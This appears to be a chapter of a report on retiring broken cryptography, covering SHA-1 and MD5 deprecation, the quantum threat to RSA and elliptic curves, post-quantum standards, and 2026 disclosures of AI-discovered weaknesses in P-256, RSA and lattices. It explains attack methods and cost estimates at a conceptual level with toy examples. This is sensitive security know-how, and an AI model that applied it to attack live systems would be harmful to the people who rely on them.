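In March 2006, a year after the theoretical attack, NIST told US federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for digital signatures as soon as practical. After 2010 they had to use SHA-2, a newer family of hash functions that NIST first published in 2001 (NIST, 2022).

Hardly anyone outside government followed that timetable. Stevens and colleagues say one of the main reasons was that companies thought an actual collision was impractical. Barker and colleagues also blame compatibility, since many existing protocols used SHA-1 signatures to check the identity of the other party. NIST had to keep allowing these signatures in some protocols, including TLS.

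According to SecurityWeek, certification authorities had stopped issuing SHA-1 certificates by the start of 2017, just before the first collision. Chrome, Firefox and Microsoft's browsers began rejecting such certificates from public authorities in the first half of that year.

After Leurent and Peyrin published their attack, NIST (2022) set 31 December 2030 as the last day for using SHA-1 to protect new data. The deadline covers even applications where collisions don't matter, such as message authentication codes, where an attacker who doesn't know the key can't compute the hashes. The date still stands. Barker and colleagues repeated it in December 2025, and NIST left it unchanged when it updated its news page in April 2026. But on 3 December 2026, NIST (2026) said that advances in AI made it urgent to re-evaluate cryptographers' projections, so an earlier date would not be surprising.

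| | MD5 | SHA-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | 1991 | 1995 |
| Cost of a collision if the design had no flaws | 2^64 | 2^80 |
| First serious weakness | 1993 | 2005 |
| First collision | 2004 | 2017 |
| First chosen-prefix collision | 2007 | 2019 (published 2020) |
| Web authorities stop issuing certificates with it | early 2009 | by January 2017 |
| NIST's end date | none, as it was never a NIST standard | end of 2030 |

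MD5 users had eleven years between the first serious weakness and the first collision, and SHA-1 users had twelve, but the warning about SHA-1 was much more informative. The weaknesses that researchers pointed out in MD5 in 1993 gave users little idea of what a collision would cost or when one might arrive. Wang and Yu presented a complete collision in 2004, and by 2008 a PC could find one in seconds. SHA-1 users had an estimated cost from the start and could watch it fall towards what an attacker could afford.

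Certification authorities kept using MD5 for four years after its first collision, and VeriSign acted only when it saw a forgery with its own brand's signature. With that example to learn from, they abandoned SHA-1 before anyone had shown a collision. This was still eleven years after NIST's advice, and a collision might have come much earlier if the Graz group's estimate had held up or somebody had spent more money.

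These intervals are based only on published research. Flame's developers had a chosen-prefix attack that nobody outside their circle knew about, and there is no public record of when they first had it. An organisation that waits for a public demonstration before replacing a hash function may therefore act too late.

### What retirement changes

The algorithms continue to exist after the dates in the table. NIST plans to remove SHA-1 from its official hash standard, but the specification will remain available because people may need it to handle data they protected before 2031. Stevens's collision-finding code for MD5 has been public since 2009.

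To profit from a collision, a forger needs somebody who will still sign one of the two documents and a victim whose software will accept the signature on the other. Retiring a hash function can remove either one. VeriSign stopped signing with MD5, and browser makers stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates, which also protected users from any forgery made earlier and kept in reserve. Nobody had to find the forgers or persuade them to give up their tools.

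Retiring a hash function works because the people who can refuse to accept it are the ones at risk or, like browser makers, act for them. Nobody can take an old AI model away from someone who has a copy, just as nobody can take away a forger's tools, but often nobody can prevent the harm by refusing something, as a browser can by rejecting certificates that use a broken hash. A bank can stop accepting a familiar voice as proof of identity once software can imitate voices, but most harm that a model could help with doesn't depend on the victim accepting anything.

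Those who can refuse broken cryptography differ in how many others their decisions affect. NIST acts mainly through procurement. The federal government may not buy cryptographic products that still use SHA-1 after 2030, but companies that don't sell to the government can ignore this rule. Browser makers' decisions affect every website, and they can act quickly when they want to. On 3 December 2026 Chrome announced that from 15 March 2027 it plans to reject website certificates that depend on an authority's key on the elliptic curve P-256. Hurst (2026) points out in *Where else does P-256 live?* that this is about fifteen weeks' notice.

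In *SHA1 removal due to new NIST requirements*, a discussion in Mozilla's bug tracker, a developer explained that Firefox already rejected SHA-1 signatures on certificates. But Mozilla was still signing browser extensions with SHA-1, so Firefox switched the function back on for them. The developers couldn't remove that exception until they had dealt with the extensions.

Some systems can keep a broken function and reject only the inputs that exploit it. A known type of collision attack leaves recognisable traces, and Stevens and colleagues offered code that checks files for them. This is useful for a system like Git, which tracks versions of code and identified every file by its SHA-1 hash. The code detects only known kinds of attack, so it might miss a new one that leaves different traces.

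Old documents are harder to deal with than new ones. NIST's draft *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (2024) has separate rules for creating protection and checking it. It disallows new SHA-1 signatures but permits "legacy use", which includes checking signatures made when SHA-1 was still acceptable. SHA-1's other applications are deprecated until the end of 2030, meaning that users may continue at their own risk, and disallowed after that. Even then, users may still process data they have already protected.

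A complete ban would cause problems because a court may have to check the signature on a twenty-year-old contract. But the exception for old signatures is safe only if the signature really is old. Forgers can put any date on a document, just as Sotirov and colleagues dated their certificate to 2004. Anyone who relies on an old SHA-1 signature therefore needs independent evidence of its age, such as a copy that a third party archived before collisions became affordable.

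## RSA and elliptic curves: migrating before a quantum computer exists

RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography handle most of the key exchanges and signatures on the internet. Cryptographers have known since 1994 that a large quantum computer would break both. Nobody has built one yet, so standards bodies have had time to choose replacements and set dates for migrating to them. In December 2026, the US government announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. It did not name the algorithms, and some organisations that had planned to finish migrating around 2030 decided to do so much sooner.

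### What RSA and elliptic curves assume

An RSA key starts with two large random primes, p and q. The owner multiplies them to get N, publishes N and a number e, and keeps secret a number d, chosen so that e × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). To encrypt a message m, written as a number smaller than N, the sender computes m^e and keeps only the remainder after dividing by N. The owner raises that remainder to the power d, again keeps only the remainder after dividing by N, and gets m back. For example, if p = 3 and q = 11, then N is 33, and the owner can use e = 3 and d = 7. The sender encrypts the message 4 by computing 4^3 = 64, which leaves a remainder of 31. The owner decrypts it by computing 31^7, which leaves a remainder of 4.

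Anyone who can split N into p and q can calculate d at once, so RSA is secure only if factoring is hard. Nobody has proved that it is, or that an attacker has to factor N at all. The evidence is that people have worked on the problem for about 350 years, as the computer scientist Steven Bellovin notes in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026). The best published method for ordinary computers, the general number field sieve, takes a time that grows roughly as

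e^(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

This running time grows faster than any power of the key length but much more slowly than that of an exhaustive search, which is why RSA keys have to be so long.

Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different problem. Two points on such a curve can be added to get a third. The private key is a whole number k, and the public key is the point kP, the sum of k copies of a standard point P. Computing kP is quick even for an enormous k, but recovering k from P and kP, which is called the discrete logarithm problem, appears to be very slow. For a well-chosen curve, the number of steps the best published method takes is about the square root of the number of points. A curve with about 2^256 points therefore offers about 128 bits of security, with keys a twelfth as long as RSA needs. The two most common curves of this size are P-256, a NIST standard,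 and Curve25519, which WireGuard uses.

RSA dates from 1978, and Bellovin writes that it was the only public-key algorithm available when the commercial internet began in 1994. In 2005 the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's classified systems, urged people to move from RSA to elliptic curves. By 2015 it had started to worry about quantum computers, and it advised anyone who had not yet moved to save the money for the later migration to quantum-resistant algorithms.

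### Shor's algorithm

The mathematician Peter Shor published the quantum attack in 1994. A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a combination of 0 and 1, and a row of qubits can be in a combination of a huge number of values. Reading the qubits gives only one of those values, more or less at random, so a quantum computer that tried every possible factor at once would most likely return a wrong one. Shor instead turned factoring into a search for a repeating pattern, which a quantum computer can find quickly.

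1. Choose a number a that has no factor in common with N, and consider the remainders of a, a², a³ and so on after division by N. They eventually repeat, with some period r.
2. Put the qubits into a combination of very many exponents x, and compute the remainder of a^x for all of them together. An operation called the quantum Fourier transform then makes most values that don't fit the period cancel out, so that reading the qubits gives a number from which an ordinary computer can usually work out r.
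3. If r is even, (a^(r/2) − 1) × (a^(r/2) + 1) is a multiple of N. Unless the second bracket is itself a multiple of N, each bracket shares a factor with N, and an ordinary computer finds it easily. If this fails, start again with another a.

For N = 21 and a = 2, the remainders are 2, 4, 8, 16, 11, 1, and then 2 again, so r is 6. Half of r is 3, and 2^3 = 8, so the brackets are 8 − 1 = 7 and 8 + 1 = 9, which share the factors 7 and 3 with 21. According to the anonymous website *Is RSA broken?*, 21 is the largest number anyone has factored with Shor's algorithm on real hardware.

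A similar search breaks elliptic-curve cryptography. If the public key is Q = kP, the point xP + yQ stays the same when y increases by 1 and x decreases by k, so finding this pattern gives k.

The number of steps in the quantum attack grows roughly as the cube of the key length, so doubling the length of an RSA key makes the attack take only about eight times as long. Defenders can't protect RSA by lengthening the key, as they can with AES, so they have to switch to a system based on a different mathematical problem. Elliptic-curve keys are shorter and need fewer qubits to break, so cryptographers expected them to be broken before RSA.

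### How large the machine would have to be

Real qubits are noisy, so a long calculation must combine many of them to make each reliable qubit. Estimates of the machine's size therefore depend heavily on error correction. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that factoring a 2,048-bit RSA number would take 20 million noisy qubits and about eight hours. In 2025 Gidney, who works at Google, lowered the qubit count to under one million, with a running time of less than a week. The security company Hive Systems' *AI Encryption Warning* gives the same two qubit counts and cites a Global Risk Institute survey in which experts put the chance of such a machine within ten years at 28% to 49%.

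The twentyfold fall came from better algorithms and error correction, not better qubits, so a defender who watched only hardware would have missed it. Hardware is improving too. Coker (2026) reports in *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* that Microsoft has warned a machine able to break public-key cryptography could appear within five years. Bellovin points out that predictions still vary widely, including on whether anyone will build such a machine at all.

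Waiting to migrate until it is clear whether a quantum computer will be able to break RSA and elliptic curves would be risky, partly because spies can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later. The migration also takes years.

### The new standards and their deadlines

NIST ran an open competition for replacements and published its first three standards in 2024. ML-KEM is for agreeing on keys, while ML-DSA and the third standard, which is built on hash functions, are for signatures. In a TLS handshake, the browser sends an ML-KEM public key. The server uses it to wrap a random secret, which only the browser's private key can unwrap. ML-KEM and ML-DSA both depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids. Research that Anthropic published in November 2026 has raised some long-term doubts about these problems.

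NIST's report IR 8547, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), completed in October, sets the timetable for retiring the old algorithms. NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic curves after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026) explains that the 2024 draft applied the 2030 date only to smaller key sizes, such as 2,048-bit RSA, while the final version applies it to every approved size. This makes sense if the threat is Shor's algorithm, because a longer RSA key adds little protection against it.

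IR 8547 also helps agencies carry out Executive Order 14412, which President Trump signed in June 2026. The order requires agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum key establishment by the end of 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. They have until 2035 to finish the rest, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). Key establishment comes first because attackers can record encrypted conversations now and decrypt them later, but they can't use a signature key they break later to log in to a server today.

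| Who | What has to move | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | their own systems | first half of 2027 |
| Australia, Canada, Japan, UK | milestones for critical government systems | 2028 to 2030 |
| Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft | everything | 2029 |
| US agencies, most important systems | key establishment | end of 2030 |
| US agencies, most important systems | signatures | end of 2031 |
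| US agencies, everything else | all public-key cryptography | 2035 |

NIST itself, quoted by Coker, said the federal deadlines "leave little margin". They may get tighter. On 3 December NIST told organisations to speed up their plans aggressively, starting with high-risk systems, and it intends to publish a faster timetable soon (Soghoian 2026, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*).

### Key exchange first, signatures later

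Deployment has gone much further for key exchange than for signatures. Apple, Amazon's cloud business, IBM and Meta have started building the new algorithms into their products. The most widely available option is a hybrid that combines ML-KEM with Curve25519, so that an attacker has to break both. The NSA used to advise against hybrids but explicitly allowed them in December 2026. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026), who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, takes the change as a sign of how much of a hurry the agency is in.

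Key exchange is the easier half of the migration because a browser and a server benefit as soon as both support the new method, which TLS already lets them negotiate. It adds only about a kilobyte of data in each direction.

A new signature algorithm doesn't protect a website until browsers stop trusting the old one. If a site buys an ML-DSA certificate but its visitors' browsers still trust an authority with an elliptic-curve key, anyone who breaks that key can issue a certificate in the site's name, as the researchers with the forged MD5 authority could have done in 2008. Valsorda calls this migration hard for that reason, and also considers ML-DSA far less available than the hybrid. Signature size is another obstacle, since the smallest ML-DSA signature takes up 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for one on P-256, and a TLS connection usually involves several.

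For systems that can't get ML-DSA in time, the NSA suggests 3,072-bit RSA or the larger curve P-384. Shor's algorithm would break both, so an organisation that chooses either will have to migrate again.

### Factoring records and short RSA keys

People with ordinary computers and AI models made RSA somewhat easier to attack while governments prepared for quantum computers. A company founded by RSA's inventors published a list of numbers for others to factor, and in early 2026 the largest one anybody had factored was 829 bits long. *New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026) reports that Eric Lu announced the factors of RSA-260, an 862-bit number, on 3 September. Sixteen days later Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored the 896-bit number RSA-896 with the company's model Claude. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two primes, which anyone can multiply to check the result.

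Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics processors (GPUs), but the mathematical method was still the number field sieve. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, reports that the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, equivalent to roughly 1,100 GPUs running continuously. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, notes that the GPUs would otherwise have been idle.

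The formula for the sieve gives a rough estimate of 30 times the work of RSA-896 for a 1,024-bit key, or some 900 GPU-years. With 10,000 processors that would take about a month, if the software scaled perfectly and memory were no obstacle. Hive Systems claims that anyone who can rent a data centre full of GPUs can now break a 1,024-bit key. That is plausible, but nobody has done it publicly. By the same formula, a 2,048-bit key would take about 35 billion times the work of RSA-896, or a trillion GPU-years.

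In November, Google DeepMind published two results on 1,024-bit RSA. Its AI agents, working with cryptographers, found ways to forge signatures and factor keys with fewer resources, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. Antipov (2026), in the Russian report *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, reports that one forgery takes four billion queries and mentions a 3.5-fold reduction in computation. An attacker querying a device that holds the key and answers a thousand queries a second would need about 46 days of uninterrupted access.

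US agencies have not been allowed to create signatures with 1,024-bit keys since the end of 2013. These results mainly threaten people who missed an earlier migration, who can still fix the problem by switching to a longer key.

### What the government and the companies disclosed

On 2 December 2026, the White House Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies and the companies had together assessed that these discoveries did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, the NSA told the owners of classified and military systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography.

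Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle replied that evening that they supported the government's guidance and were helping others to follow it. Their statement had no technical details. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, confirmed on social media that his company had been "briefed on something" and called it a big deal, as quoted in ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026).

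Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the government had been referring to their findings. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the flaws while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed, and a software patch can't remove them. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics, and are unrelated to Anthropic's published work on lattices. The companies are withholding their methods and have restricted access to the findings. They also plan to migrate their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

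Neither the government nor the companies have named an affected algorithm, the cost of an attack, or the type of computer it needs.

### What outsiders infer

Valsorda concluded within hours that 256-bit elliptic curves, including P-256 and Curve25519, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. His main evidence is the NSA's guidance, which lists algorithms that organisations should look for in their systems. The list doesn't include RSA, but it includes every elliptic curve except P-384 and P-521. It also includes pairing-based cryptography, a family of more elaborate schemes that mostly use curves about as strong as P-256. Valsorda also thinks the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a new quantum algorithm would be a serious threat only if someone had also made great progress in building a quantum computer, and the NSA didn't mention any such progress.

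The list may simply be the NSA's standing policy, repeated with more urgency. The agency had never approved the listed algorithms for classified systems under its current rules, and Matishak and Martin stress that the guidance doesn't call any of them broken. Hive Systems adds that the agency discouraged small curves years ago.

That explanation doesn't fit everything. The NSA still accepts 2,048-bit RSA in some older systems, and NIST rates that at only 112 bits of security, less than the 128 bits expected of P-256. If the NSA had no new concern about P-256, it would have little reason to treat the curve as the more urgent problem. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) reached a conclusion similar to Valsorda's, but added that a reliable source had told him P-256 "was broken". He noted that cryptographers call any algorithm "broken" if it is weaker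 than expected, and he doubts that anyone can attack working systems yet. The day after the warning, Chrome announced a plan to reject certificates that depend on an authority's P-256 key, which also suggests a concern about this curve in particular.

P-256 therefore seems likely to have a weakness, but its severity is unknown. int08h (2026), a security engineer, notes in the blog post *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* that no public paper describes the weakness and that outsiders don't know whether it extends to other curves. If it affects Curve25519, every WireGuard user will need a new version of the protocol, perhaps long before a quantum computer arrives.

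People disagree more about RSA. Constantin (2026), in *Prince*, reports that Prince advised everyone to assume RSA is affected too. His advice carries some weight because he had been briefed, but he may only have meant that the assumption is prudent. Bellovin disagrees. Because the NSA is willing to keep using RSA, he suspects that AI systems have made no progress on factoring, or possibly that they have proved it to be hard. DeepMind's result on 1,024-bit keys was some progress, so it is safer to infer only that the NSA knows of no large advance against RSA. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thinks people are reading too much into the whole affair.

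### Migrating without knowing the cost of an attack

The secrecy makes planning difficult. SHA-1 users had published estimates of what a collision would cost, while P-256 users know only that some experts are worried. They have years if an attack takes 2^100 operations, but would need to act immediately if it takes 2^70.

Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, fears that people will panic and replace their cryptography too fast, which can take important systems down. He compares the situation to the Y2K repairs, but without the years of planning and testing that made those successful. He wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them talk.

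Publishing the attack would help defenders decide what to replace first, but it would also help attackers, and no operator can replace every P-256 key in a week. The group that forged the MD5 certificate withheld its improved method for only a few months. Removing elliptic curves from the internet will take much longer, and other people may find the same weakness in the meantime, since American laboratories aren't the only ones doing this research, as Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge.

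In November, OpenAI told its researchers to stop using AI on problems that might break cryptography. According to a Reuters report that Soghoian summarises, the NSA has since shut down this work at the AI companies and proposed rules for resuming it, including security clearances and an early look at any findings. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) describes the restrictions under consideration as sweeping. Schneier expects OpenAI's pause to help for only a few months, until "open-source models catch up". Such restrictions are hard to enforce on anyone using downloaded model weights to search for attacks.

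### How long the move takes

NIST had a replacement ready before any public break, as it had with SHA-1. It was preparing for a quantum computer, but the replacement will also help against the labs' discoveries if the labs are right that these do not affect the new standards. Housley's advice to have a second, independent set of algorithms in use before the first one fails was sound, even though the warning may have come from something other than quantum computing.

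Early preparation has not made the migration short. The NSA announced in 2015 that it was preparing for quantum-resistant algorithms, NIST took until 2024 to standardise them, and federal systems can keep the last of the old algorithms until 2035, twenty years after the announcement and eleven after the standards. The Triple DES migration took 23 years, and the earlier move from RSA to elliptic curves never finished. Some of those who ignored the NSA's 2005 advice to move to elliptic curves are now under less pressure, because they still use RSA, which the agency accepts as a stopgap, while those who adopted P-256 may have to hurry.

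Equipment causes part of the delay. The NSA warned that buying hardware without quantum-resistant algorithms now could mean expensive replacements later. IR 8547 tells agencies to check their suppliers' cryptography as well as their own, because outdated components leave the whole system outdated.

The companies that found the weaknesses hope to finish migrating by mid-2027 because they run their own systems and can decide when to change them. A federal agency has to wait for the makers of its software, chips and network equipment, and then for everyone it communicates with.

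## Lattice cryptography in late 2026: doubts about the replacement

The main replacements for RSA and elliptic curves, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on the difficulty of lattice problems. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves some of these problems much faster than cryptographers had thought possible, but only when the keys are enormous. At the key sizes in use, it is far slower than existing attacks. The result gives no reason to return to RSA, but it makes it less certain that the new standards will last for decades. Much of the internet already depends on them. *人类最强加密防线被破解* (每日天使, 2026), a Chinese account of the episode, cites Cloudflare's figure that 73% of human traffic on its network uses post-quantum encryption.

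### Learning with errors

Learning with errors (LWE), which the computer scientist Oded Regev introduced in 2005, is the problem of solving equations that may each be slightly wrong. Suppose the secret is x = 4 and y = 7, and all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 17. Three correct equations are

2x + 5y = 9
11x + 3y = 14
6x + 9y = 2

and anyone can find x and y from two of them. The owner of the secret instead changes some of the right-hand sides by 1 and publishes

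2x + 5y ≈ 10
11x + 3y ≈ 14
6x + 9y ≈ 1

An attacker who treats the first two equations as exact gets x = 14 and y = 10, which is far from the secret. Those values make the left side of the third equation 4 instead of 1, so the attacker can tell that the answer is wrong, but not how to correct it. There are only 289 possible pairs, so the attacker can easily try them all, but the smallest version of ML-KEM has 512 unknowns and uses remainders after division by 3,329. The usual way to solve so many equations is to combine them and eliminate one unknown at a time, but this also combines the errors, which soon become large enough to hide the answer.

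The published equations can serve as a public key. To send a bit, the sender adds up a random selection of them, and for a 1 also adds about half of 17 to the right-hand side. Adding the first two gives 13x + 8y ≈ 7, so a 1 becomes 13x + 8y ≈ 15. The owner, who knows x and y, calculates that the left side is 6. The difference is 9, close to half of 17, so the bit is 1. For a 0, the difference would have been 1, which is the accumulated error.

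The three right-hand sides can be treated as a point in space. Every choice of x and y gives a point, and these points, together with all their shifts by multiples of 17, form a regular grid called a lattice. The published point (10, 14, 1) lies just off the grid point (9, 14, 2), and finding the secret means finding that grid point. This is easy in three dimensions and seems to be extremely hard in hundreds.

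### Why the standards use structured lattices

In the plain version of LWE, all the coefficients on the left are random, and cryptographers call the resulting lattice unstructured. A system with 512 equations in 512 unknowns has 262,144 coefficients. Designers can shrink the system by making each row determine the next. In a ring version with four unknowns, the row after 2, 5, 11, 3 is −3, 2, 5, 11. The last number moves to the front with its sign changed, and the others move one place to the right. This is the same as multiplying polynomials under the rule that x^n equals −1, where n, the degree, is the number of entries in a row.

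ML-KEM and ML-DSA use a compromise called a module lattice, which arranges several such blocks in a grid. The smallest version of ML-KEM has a 2 × 2 grid of blocks of degree 256, so 1,024 numbers determine all 262,144 coefficients. The number of blocks along a side is the rank, k, and larger versions of ML-KEM have rank 3 or 4 with the same degree.

Structure makes the multiplication much faster, and each multiplication produces 256 useful values. The smallest version of ML-KEM has an 800-byte public key. FrodoKEM, a comparable design on unstructured lattices, needs 9,616 bytes, and the difference matters to a server that sets up thousands of connections a second.

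Cryptographers knew that an attacker might exploit the pattern too. The survey *Beyond LWE* (2026) describes earlier quantum algorithms for ideal lattices, the most structured kind. These algorithms find vectors too long to help break real keys, but they showed that structure could matter. Still, Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the most practical attacks essentially ignore the structure, so designers set key sizes as if structured lattices were as hard as unstructured ones.

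In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) recalls asking people, when NIST made its choice, why not just accept larger keys. He never got an answer that fully made sense to him. The best answer is probably that people won't use a standard they find too slow. ML-KEM spread as quickly as it did partly because it adds almost no overhead for a browser. But that argument is weaker for a government archive or a signing key in a satellite, where an extra ten kilobytes would hardly matter.

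### What Anthropic found

Anthropic released four papers with a total of 541 pages and 132 main theorems. An unreleased version of Claude discovered the results, and AI models wrote the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

According to 每日天使, the attack in the longest paper divides a module lattice into a chain of smaller lattices, starting with the densest, where the points are packed most tightly. For suitable LWE problems, the secret and its errors lie in that densest lattice, so finding it solves the problem. A quantum computer draws random samples from a related lattice, and an ordinary computer uses them to reconstruct the chain layer by layer. A quick final calculation confirms the answer.

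The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, gives the running time in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Ignoring smaller factors, it is

n^(poly(k) × log n),

where poly(k) is some polynomial in the rank. If k stays fixed, this is n^O(log n), known as quasi-polynomial time. It grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than the exponential time that earlier attacks needed.

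Before the paper came out, Aaronson wrote that nobody could still consider these structured problems hard for quantum computers. After seeing it, he qualified this in an update that Tsai (2026) quotes in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*. He noted that the cost is also exponential in a polynomial of the rank, so the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can improve that part of the cost.

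The other three papers make unstructured lattices look somewhat safer. They contain new reductions that tie the security of certain LWE problems to older lattice problems. One also constructs a public-key encryption scheme whose security proof needs only an assumption about ordinary computers. Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured systems, and no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system.

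### Asymptotic and concrete security

An asymptotic result describes how the computation needed for an attack grows as keys get larger. Concrete security is the amount of computation needed to attack one particular key. An attack that takes n^O(log n) steps can be efficient asymptotically but impractical against a particular key, because the notation leaves out a constant in the exponent.

Two imaginary attacks illustrate how much this can matter. One takes 2^(n/2) operations and the other takes n^(16 × log n), with the logarithm to base 2. The second is quasi-polynomial, and the notation hides constants like the 16.

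| Degree n | Exponential attack | Quasi-polynomial attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 | 2^1,024 |
| 1,024 | 2^512 | 2^1,600 |
| 8,192 | 2^4,096 | 2^2,704 |
| 65,536 | 2^32,768 | 2^4,096 |

The second attack eventually wins by an enormous margin, but only at sizes where both are hopeless.

For the real algorithm, CIRG used AI models to optimise the attack and estimate the computation it would need. Even under assumptions that favour the attacker, 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. 每日天使 reports that for a lattice of rank 1,024, one run of the decoding circuit would use up about 2^840 copies of a quantum state. The attack would require quantum computers that do not exist and would run for longer than the life of the galaxy, according to Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026).

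ML-KEM and ML-DSA also benefit from reaching higher security levels by increasing k, because the attack works poorly with a larger k. The attack becomes relatively better as the degree n increases, and FN-DSA, another signature scheme that NIST has selected, doubles its degree from 512 to 1,024 for its stronger version. FN-DSA may therefore be more vulnerable to an improved attack, although Ryan considers all these degrees far too small for the present attack to work.

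CIRG thinks it reasonable to expect improvements to the algorithm soon, but leaves open whether they will reduce the computation needed to break real keys. Its estimate of far more than 2^1000 operations applies only to the algorithm as published. Since that version needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, ML-KEM's estimated security has not fallen. The argument for expecting it to stay at that level is weaker, though, because that argument assumed that attackers could gain little from structure.

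### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A month earlier, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, another widely held belief about hard problems, had turned out to be false. It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle in which n switches can each be on or off and must satisfy a list of conditions such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 9 is on". Trying every setting takes up to 2^n attempts. Faster methods exist, but the hypothesis held that every method needs exponential time on some puzzles, with an exponent that grows at least in proportion to n. Theorists had used the hypothesis for years to argue that many other problems have no fast solution.

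On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had refuted it. The model's algorithm counts all the solutions to such a puzzle, and Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science*, gives the running time that Lean verified as roughly 2 to the power

O(n × (log log n)² / √(log n)).

The fraction multiplying n shrinks to zero, which is enough to refute the hypothesis, but it does so very slowly. Even if the hidden constant were 1, the exponent would not drop permanently below n until n passed 2^65,536.

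In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the claimed refutation's own settings to work out how large a puzzle must be before the algorithm does anything other than exhaustive search. The version in the main text searches exhaustively on every puzzle with fewer than 2^(10^10) variables. A second version, in an appendix, does the same on every puzzle with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. The observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms, so no computer could store a puzzle on which either version saves any work.

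Encryption standards do not rest directly on this hypothesis, but CIRG mentions recent attacks that use its refutation against structured lattices. These attacks run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. They are separate from Anthropic's algorithm, so two lines of research have weakened the theoretical case for structured lattices within weeks, though neither has led to a practical attack.

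### From private disclosure to public advice

Anthropic sent drafts of its results to the US government and to several of CIRG's cryptographers on 16 November. By the end of the month, there were rumours that somebody had broken most of the internet's encryption. In *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, Otto (2026) traces part of the speculation to a Guardian report on 28 November about significant findings inside AI laboratories.

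The secret came out after Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive who knew about the work, posted a hash of the main paper's title so that he could later prove he had known it. Anyone who guesses a title can check it against the hash, and Michael DeBono used two AI models to generate plausible titles until one matched. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi said the same day that he had a copy of the paper and that it did not concern RSA, according to Constantin (2026), *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’*.

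Anthropic published everything that evening and said that its "long-term confidence" in structured lattices had fallen. Aaronson could not see why Anthropic hadn't released the paper as soon as the rumours began, since the attack threatened nobody. The delay's one benefit was that the first headlines could include an independent estimate of the resources the attack would need. But for a result this impractical, two weeks of secrecy probably caused more alarm than they prevented.

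CIRG recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because a far smaller quantum computer could break the systems being replaced. It advised organisations to use the highest security level each application can support, to combine schemes with different mathematical foundations, and to build systems that let them replace a single scheme quickly. It also wants NIST to standardise more varied designs, even if they are less efficient. Ryan told people already using ML-KEM to do nothing for now, because they are more likely to expose data through a mistake in a rushed change than through this attack. Two days later, the US government told organisations to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography because of other, undisclosed findings.

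### SIKE, HQC and the value of different mathematics

SIKE failed without any theoretical warning. Its private key was a secret route between elliptic curves of a special kind, and users also had to publish where the route took certain points so that both sides could compute the same key. The underlying method dated from 2011. In July 2022 NIST kept SIKE in its competition for further study, and within weeks Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used the published points and a theorem from 1997 to reconstruct the route. Their attack broke even the version with the longest keys in less than a day on one processor core.

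Few people were exposed. Google and Cloudflare had tested SIKE on real browser connections in 2019, but only in a hybrid with Curve25519. The browser and server derived the final key from the secrets of both exchanges, so breaking SIKE was not enough to read the recorded test traffic.

NIST chose HQC as a backup for ML-KEM in March 2025, long before Anthropic's result, and said that year that it expected to finish the standard in 2027. HQC relies on error-correcting codes, which engineers normally use to repair damaged data. Its private key lets the holder remove errors that look random to anyone else. An HQC ciphertext is about 4.5 kilobytes, roughly six times the size of one from the smallest version of ML-KEM. Signatures already have an alternative in NIST's third standard, which depends only on hash functions.

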